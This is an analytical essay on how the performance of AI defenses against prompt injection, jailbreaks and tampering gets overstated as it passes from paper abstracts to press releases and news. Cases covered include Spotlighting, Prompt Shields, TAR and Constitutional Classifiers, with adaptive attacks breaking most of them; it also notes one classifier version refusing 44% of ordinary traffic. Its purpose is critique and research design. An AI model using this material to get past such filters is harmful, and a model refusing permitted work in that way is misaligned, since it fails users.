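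In May 2025, Microsoft added Spotlighting to its Azure AI Foundry service as a preview. In its announcement, Microsoft promised "to detect and block prompt injection attacks in real time", and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Spotlighting "can detect prompt injection attacks". The method in the paper makes a model less likely to obey an attack, and the product's documentation describes it in the same way, but the method does not detect or block attacks.

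In a longer post on the preview, Microsoft told developers that Spotlighting had reduced attack success rates "from over 50% to below 2%" in experiments with GPT-family models, "while maintaining task performance". This accurately repeats the paper's abstract, which omits that every test document carried the same kind of simple attack and that, on GPT-3.5-Turbo, the low success rate and the maintained performance came from different versions of Spotlighting. The post also cites OWASP's ranking of prompt injection as the top security risk for this kind of software, which is a good reason to want a defense but isn't evidence that Spotlighting works.

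Two months later, *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) gave the most careful account. It distinguishes probabilistic defenses, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which rule out a particular attack by design. Spotlighting and Prompt Shields are probabilistic. When a researcher showed that an attacker could smuggle data out through the web address of an image, Microsoft closed off that route, which is a deterministic defense. The company writes that it doesn't rely on blocking every injection and tries to design its systems so that a successful one does no harm. It also requires the user's approval for some risky actions, such as sending an email that Copilot has drafted.

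| Text | Success rate given | Limit stated for Spotlighting |
|---|---|---|
| Hines and colleagues, abstract | Over 50% to below 2% | Own experiments, GPT-family models |
| Zarfati, launch post | None | None |
| Microsoft, security blog | Over 20% to "below the threshold of detection" | Results depend on the model and marking method |
| roeeoz, advice for developers | None | Not enough against a sophisticated attacker |
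| Microsoft, preview post | Over 50% to below 2% | GPT-family models |
| Microsoft, July 2025 | None | Some attacks may get through |

Two of the Microsoft posts give a success rate, and two others warn that attackers may get past Spotlighting. A reader would have to find one of each to learn both things.

### Changes after the retest

Microsoft's product documentation now describes Spotlighting slightly more modestly. An earlier version, *Prompt shields content filtering*, describes it as a feature that "enhances protection". In the 2026 version, Microsoft recommends Spotlighting to customers who need "an additional defense layer", and adds that the feature sometimes causes a model to mention base64 for no apparent reason. The company doesn't explain the new wording, so the retest may not have prompted it. Neither version gives a success rate or mentions adaptive attacks. Spotlighting is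 still a preview feature, and customers have to switch it on.

In separate guidance, Microsoft tells organizations to expect some attacks to succeed and warns that "No single solution is sufficient". Its marketing is less restrained, so a manager who reads it will probably get a less accurate impression than an engineer who reads the guidance. In a June 2025 post, Microsoft called Spotlighting "a powerful new capability", and it kept that phrase when it updated the post in August 2026. In a post on its community site, Microsoft recommends Prompt Shields with Spotlighting "to neutralize hidden or embedded instructions", though it lists other controls too.

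### The dispute over guardrails

Filters that check a model's inputs or outputs are often sold as "guardrails". In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, Schulhoff describes a typical sale, admitting the account is somewhat speculative. A vendor runs automated attacks on a company's model and finds alarming failures. It then offers a guardrail that supposedly catches almost all such attacks, and the worried security chief signs a large contract.

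Schulhoff argues that the first step shows very little because automated attacks find failures in every model. The objection to the second step is that vendors usually test guardrails on static attack sets. The retest of Spotlighting supports the second objection, although Schulhoff also helped write that study.

Schulhoff also makes a weaker argument, that there are too many possible prompts for anyone to test them all, even if a guardrail catches 99% of attacks. This is true, but an attacker doesn't try prompts at random and needs only one that works, so it is more useful to know how long it takes to find one. In the main phase of Microsoft's contest, teams that eventually beat Prompt Shield failed an average of 89 times first, compared with 506 times for teams that beat the language model acting as judge. A few very persistent teams pulled up both averages.

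Schulhoff's red teaming business competes with guardrail vendors for the same budgets, but some of the post's advice favors neither, such as taking ordinary precautions like restricting what data an agent can reach. Schulhoff also sees some use for very narrow filters, for example one that keeps a chatbot from discussing competitors.

The contest provides the strongest evidence for filters. About 24,400 emails made the assistant send the exact message the attacker wanted, and the detectors caught about 21,400 of them, or 88%. Filters also seem to weaken the attacks they miss. Of the emails that escaped detection, 4% got the assistant to use its email tool, compared with 19% of those that a detector flagged. To succeed, an attacker has to hide the instructions from the filter but keep them clear enough for the model to follow. Abdelnabi and colleagues take the blocked attacks as evidence of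 the detectors' practical value. The contestants were motivated and knew what defenses they faced, so a casual attacker would presumably do worse.

Prompt Shield, the product Microsoft sells, did poorly on the same data. The researchers later ran the detectors on all the emails that had triggered the tool, with settings that caused no false alarms on harmless synthetic emails. An updated Prompt Shield caught 68% of the attacks from the main phase and 49% from the second. The judge caught 99% and 97%, but costs much more to run. Microsoft's researchers deserve credit for publishing these figures, but a customer who reads only the product documentation won't find them.

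Schulhoff also warns that guardrails make companies overconfident, a risk that can't be ruled out from the contest's numbers alone. Suppose a filter stops 90% of attacks. If the company doesn't change what its agent can do, the expected damage falls to a tenth. But if the company now feels safe enough to let the agent make payments, and each successful attack then costs 20 times as much, the expected damage is twice what it was without the filter.

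Limiting those powers isn't a complete solution either. Poireault reports that Ariel Fogel, the OWASP contributor who called prompt injection unresolved, described cases in which a list of approved commands had made an attack easier because the commands the attacker needed were already on it. Fogel recommends monitoring agents as they work and being able to stop them quickly. This may be good advice, but Fogel also works for a security vendor, Pillar Security.

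### What buyers do with the figures

The people who describe how companies choose these products often have something to sell. Schulhoff's story of the worried security chief is one example. Another is Microsoft's post on the release of Prompt Shields, which presents the insurer AXA as a customer that added the product "to prevent any jailbreaking of the model". This shows that a large company uses the product, but not what AXA read before choosing it, whether it ran its own attacks, or whether its contract mentions adaptive testing.

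Buyers who want to run a test can start with the contest's data, since the organizers published all 208,095 distinct prompts. Even without further adaptation, these prompts are much harder than the usual test sets. GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, had failed at most 0.2% of the time on other tests for agents, but the replayed emails succeeded against it 22.8% of the time. But the set covers little besides sending emails, and a good score will mean less each year because vendors can now train their filters on the prompts.

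No one knows whether news coverage changes what companies buy. An experiment like those on medical spin could provide some evidence. Researchers could show security managers a product page, giving half of them only the "below 2%" figure and the other half the test conditions and contest results as well. They could then ask whether the managers would switch Spotlighting on and what other protection they would want. This would measure intentions, not purchases. Microsoft could measure actual use, because customers have to enable Spotlighting themselves. A drop in use after October 2025 would suggest that customers had heard about the retest, although higher token costs or better models could also explain it.

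## The cases compared

Spotlighting is the last of the seven cases. The table compares all seven, with defensive distillation representing the image-classifier defenses. The sixth case is the study that broke twelve defenses, so its claim is that defenses fail.

| Case | Claim in the abstract | Caveat in the paper | What the coverage kept | What later tests found | Did the outlet return to the story? |
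|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Attack success cut from 95% to under 0.5% on one network | One attack tested; 5.11% on a second network | Little or no news; later papers repeated the 0.5% | New attacks succeeded every time | No story to return to |
| TAR | Attackers "cannot" remove it in "thousands of steps" | Two of 28 attacks worked | WIRED: the method isn't perfect | Repeating the same attacks restored most of the lost score | No follow-up known |
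| *Deep Ignorance* | "Substantial resistance" up to 10,000 steps | The model can use dangerous information in the prompt | Fortune: "harder to tamper with" | Filtering is still the most durable option, but cheap to undo in some other models | No follow-up known |
| Instruction hierarchy | "Drastically increases robustness" | Likely still vulnerable to powerful attacks | The Verge: agents will need more guardrails | Common injections still worked days later | No follow-up known |
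| Constitutional Classifiers | No universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours | The version people attacked refused 44% of ordinary traffic | Some stories: "too many" refusals | One universal jailbreak within a week; a much stronger successor | The Decoder updated once, too early |
| Twelve broken defenses | Success "above 90% for most" | Rates not comparable; filters still useful | "Most", followed by "All collapsed" | No repeat of the study known | No follow-up known |
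| Spotlighting | Attack success cut from over 50% to below 2% | No adaptive test | Microsoft's own post: the 2% figure | 53% of teams in a contest beat it | Microsoft's documentation became more modest |

The last column is the least certain, because an outlet can publish a new story without linking it to the old one.

Some of the later test results were good. Filtering has held up better than its rivals, and Anthropic's second system did well against people with a strong incentive to break it. The instruction hierarchy has also improved, though slowly. In 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 Mini scored 0.84 out of 1 on conflicts between the system message and the user, and 0.95 after further training. The training did not change its score of 0.86 on conflicts between the system message and the developer.

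### Where the caveats disappeared

The next table applies the five-item check to one widely read text from each case that had one. The last column lists the first text in each case that left out the caveat a buyer would most need.

| Text | Attacker's limits | Kind of attack | Figure and conditions | Known failures | Strongest wording | First text without the caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
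| WIRED on TAR | "Attempts" instead of steps | Retraining | Wrong unit | "Not perfect", no details | "Could block" | Abstract |
| Fortune on filtering | None | "Tampering" | None | None | "Stays safe" | Press release |
| The Verge on the hierarchy | None | One well-known phrase | None | None | "Will block" | Abstract |
| VentureBeat on the classifiers | Hours, but for another version | Automatic test, misdescribed | 95%, with the later version's false refusals | No mention of the 44% | "Blocks" | Abstract |
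| VentureBeat on the twelve | Sessions, for one attack | Adaptive | Rates without a unit | No mention of the defense that did best | "All collapsed" | Abstract |
| Microsoft on Spotlighting | None | None | Below 2%, GPT-family models | None | "Detect and block" | Abstract |

Distillation fits the pattern, since its abstract didn't mention that the 0.5% came from a single attack. In six of the seven cases, then, the paper's abstract was the first text to leave out the main caveat. Someone else might pick a different caveat as the main one and get a lower count. But the result agrees with the medical studies, in which spin in a press release usually followed spin in the abstract.

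Lack of space is a poor reason to omit a limitation. *Deep Ignorance* states its limitation in one sentence. The TAR abstract could have stated its own by adding the word "easily", which Tamirisa and colleagues use in the introduction to the revised paper when they write that attacks "cannot easily remove the safeguard".

### Four explanations

**One possible explanation is that the abstract already overstated the result.** TAR fits this best, because the researchers knew of two successful attacks when they wrote "cannot". *Deep Ignorance* is evidence against it, because its abstract was careful but its publicity was still inaccurate. Even so, that abstract omits two points from the paper's discussion of limitations, which says that such tests give only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve and that other kinds of tampering would probably work better.

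**The developer or press office overstated it.** The clearest example is Oxford's press release on filtering, which used "stops" in the headline and set a lead author's "no basis" in large type. OpenAI's handling of the instruction hierarchy is nearly as clear an example. The company's written announcement was cautious. Johann Rehberger, whose tests Willison reported, pointed out that it described the method in terms of "safety" and never used the word "security". But OpenAI's Olivier Godement then told The Verge, without qualification, "That's exactly it."

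TAR counts against this explanation because its developers were more candid outside the paper than in the abstract. They announced the problem with their training data themselves, and Mazeika told an audience that the model had lost ordinary abilities.

**The journalist or headline writer overstated the claim.** VentureBeat's article on the twelve defenses, *Researchers broke every AI defense they tested*, fits this explanation best. The abstract it drew on had the qualifier "for most" in its key sentence, but the article opens with a much broader claim, "Security teams are buying AI defenses that don't work".

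Second-hand stories can make a claim even stronger. TechRadar's *ChatGPT won't let you give it instruction amnesia anymore* reports that if a user tries to misalign the model, the prompt "will be rejected". The story contains two hedges, that instructions can't be erased "so easily" and that OpenAI will presumably extend the method if early tests go well, but neither is in the headline.

Journalists are easiest to defend in the case of Constitutional Classifiers, because the 44% refusal rate was not in Anthropic's abstract or blog post.

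The Decoder's update on Anthropic's public challenge was accurate when published, but Anthropic announced a universal jailbreak four days later and nobody updated the story. Knight's use of "attempts" in WIRED's story on TAR was wrong from the start, so that story is not another example of accurate reporting that went out of date.

Preprint servers don't make revisions easy to spot. The TAR paper's page displays only the newest abstract, and below it lists Tamirisa and colleagues' four versions by date and file size, with no note of what changed. A reporter who checked the page in March 2025 would have seen a claim about hundreds of steps, and would have had to open the first version to learn that it had once been thousands. The Center for AI Safety, where several of the researchers worked, lists the WIRED story on its website under the original headline.

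The first explanation covers the most cases, but more than one often applies to the same case. For the instruction hierarchy, the abstract left out the warning about powerful attacks, an executive gave an unqualified answer, and a headline stated an expectation as fact. Correcting any one of the three would have helped only some readers.

None of the four covers a claim that everyone reports faithfully but that still misleads because the test was too easy. A reporter could have repeated MetaSecAlign's 2% attack success rate with all its conditions, and readers would still not have expected the 96% that adaptive attacks reached. Nasr and colleagues suggest that defenses with near-zero rates on public tests are "often among the easiest to break", though they give no count.

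*Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, a post by the research group FAR.AI, compares two kinds of attack on a defense that the group built with the UK AI Security Institute from several layers of filters. Conventional attacks never succeeded, while an attack designed for layered defenses succeeded 71% of the time. The post mentions Anthropic's classifiers as an example of the layered approach, so a hasty writer could easily attribute the 71% to Anthropic's system, but the researchers measured it on their own.

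### Are attacks oversold too?

Six of the seven cases concern claims that a defense works, which could suggest that only defenders exaggerate. Defenders have obvious reasons to exaggerate, since vendors need customers and researchers need publications, but the evidence is weak. Schulhoff's account of how vendors sell filters is partly speculation, and the link between bolder abstracts and more media mentions comes from an observational study of machine learning in general.

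*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) argues that the field rewards attack research more than defense research. An attack paper only has to show that one system fails under some conditions, while a paper on defense has to present a method that works across many models and attackers without making the system slow or useless.

Zhang measured the imbalance by sorting the works cited in 16 review papers on AI security and privacy. After removing duplicates, Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The ratio was higher at security conferences and journals (189 to 90, or 2.1 to 1) than at AI ones (332 to 297, or 1.12 to 1). In a further set of surveys, 15 gave usable ratios, which averaged 2.15 to 1.

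These figures depend heavily on which reviews are included. One review, about attacks on models whose inner workings the attacker can't see, cites 172 attack papers and 5 defense papers. Another, about mathematically certified defenses, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defense papers. The effect of leaving out either review is easy to calculate from Zhang's list if a paper counts once for every review that cites it.

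| Reviews included | Attack papers | Defense papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 787 | 563 | 1.40 |
| Without the most attack-heavy review | 615 | 558 | 1.10 |
| Without the most defense-heavy review | 768 | 401 | 1.92 |

Of the 16 reviews, 11 cite more attacks than defenses, which supports Zhang's claim that a few outliers don't drive the imbalance. But the size of the imbalance does depend on outliers. The surveys' average attack-to-defense ratio of 2.15 is also somewhat misleading. If one survey has a ratio of 4 to 1 and another has 1 to 4, the two balance exactly, yet the average of 4 and 0.25 is 2.125. The median of the 15 surveys is 1.81, which is lower but still favors attacks.

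The sorting also involves judgment. Zhang counts tools that help people avoid facial recognition as attacks because they defeat a recognition system, although their users would probably call them a defense. The review closest to these cases, on filters against jailbreaks, cites 35 attack papers and 58 defense papers.

A more basic problem is that the number of papers doesn't measure rewards. Zhang has no data on acceptance rates, prizes, jobs or news coverage. Zhang notes that attack papers might outnumber defense papers because they take less work to write, or because companies keep their defenses secret. Zhang also acknowledges that reviews may not represent the whole field, and that mostly attack papers could be what a young field needs.

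The claim about a higher standard is more convincing. Critics do hold defenses to a high standard after publication, but conference reviewers seem more lenient. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen image-classifier defenses, all of which leading conferences had accepted despite inadequate tests. A high standard could even encourage weak tests if researchers believe that only a near-zero attack success rate will get a defense published. To avoid this, Qi and colleagues suggest rewarding defenses that protect against a weaker attacker, provided the papers state that limit openly.

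Zhang is right that attack papers can also exaggerate. Some attacks recover private training data from the updates sent during training, and they work best when each update comes from a single example, which is rare in practice. Nasr and colleagues stated the advantages they gave their attackers, but most of the coverage left them out. The press reported the one attack claim among the seven cases no more accurately than the defense claims, though one case can't show whether this is typical.

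### Why seven cases can't give a rate

Most of these cases are famous because something went wrong. When a defense worked as described and reporters described it correctly, people had little reason to write about it afterwards.

Suppose reporters cover 100 defenses and 30 later fail, a failure rate of 30%. If a writer picks six of the failures and one of the others for a closer look, the failure rate in the sample is 86%. Adding more cases chosen the same way wouldn't correct the bias.

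The studies that retested defenses have a similar problem. Nasr and colleagues didn't pick their twelve defenses at random, and Qi and colleagues chose TAR and RepNoise because both papers defined their threat models clearly and stated when the defense would fail. That is sensible, since nobody can fairly test a vague claim. But it means that careful researchers are more likely to have their defenses listed as broken than researchers who never specified what they were defending against.

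Comparing famous cases can also create false patterns. A bold abstract may attract both reporters and critics. Among famous cases, bold claims would then seem to fail more often than modest ones, even if modest claims fail just as often and nobody checks them.

"Failure" also covers a wide range of outcomes. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, a 2026 retest, raised attack success rates from under 10% to between 16% and 97%. A defense with a 16% attack success rate still stops most attempts, but a list of broken defenses would include it.

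Each of the four explanations is true of at least one of the seven cases and false of at least one other, so neither researchers, press offices nor reporters are to blame in every case. The cases show what can happen, but not how often each group is to blame.

### A study that could

To estimate a rate, researchers would have to choose the papers before anyone knew what would happen to them. They could list every preprint posted in one year whose abstract presents a defense for language models against jailbreaks, prompt injection or tampering, and draw a random sample. For the next twelve months, they would collect everything written about each paper, including press releases, company posts, news stories, reposts and machine summaries. They would have to save copies on the day of publication, since headlines change and pages disappear. They would also save each version of the preprint, so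 they could compare each story with the version of the abstract available to its writer.

Two readers would then code each text independently for the five items. They should not know how the defense did in later tests, because knowing that it failed will make the original story seem more misleading. Different pairs should code the papers and the coverage, with the outlets' names removed, so that a reader's opinion of a paper doesn't affect how they code the stories about it.

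The researchers should also name a primary outcome in advance, as in a clinical trial. A good choice would be the share of news items that omit whether anyone tried an adaptive attack. The other measures could be secondary outcomes.

The number of news items determines how precise the result would be. For a share *p* and *n* independent items, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

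With a share near 50% and 100 items, this gives 1.96 × √(0.25/100), or about 10 percentage points either way.

News stories about the same paper are not independent, because reporters often work from the same release or from each other's stories. If each paper has *m* stories, and ρ measures how alike they are on a scale from 0 to 1, the study needs 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as many stories as it would if they were independent. With four stories per paper and a ρ of 0.6, that is 2.8 times as many, so matching the precision of 100 independent stories takes 280 stories about 70 papers. If all the stories about a paper were identical, it would take 400 stories about 100 papers, because each paper would contribute only one independent observation.

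Most preprints get no news coverage. If one in ten does, the researchers would need about 700 preprints to find 70 with coverage. They could save work by coding all the covered papers and only a sample of the others, which would still show whether reporters prefer papers with bolder abstracts.

A larger sample can't correct for coding errors. If the true share is 20%, and readers misjudge 15% of texts in each direction, the measured share will be 0.20 × 0.85 + 0.80 × 0.15, or 29%. The readers should practice on a separate set of texts first, and the researchers should publish how often the readers agreed. At least one reader in each pair should have experience attacking such systems, to judge whether an attack was truly adaptive.

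The same study could test Zhang's argument by including attack papers from the same year. Coders would check whether news stories kept the conditions of an attack, such as the number of tries and the attacker's access to the system, as they do for defenses. With 100 independent stories in each group and rates near 50%, the margin of error for the difference would be about 14 percentage points, so the study could detect a large difference between the two kinds of paper but not a small one.

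Finally, someone would have to find out which defenses hold up. A team of attackers could retest a random subset, spending the same number of hours on each defense. Waiting for critics would bring back the selection problem, because they would pick the famous defenses. Retesting would be the most expensive part of the study, and a defense that survived 40 hours of attacks might still fail after 400. But it would show whether the defenses in papers that state their limits are stronger, or only described more honestly.
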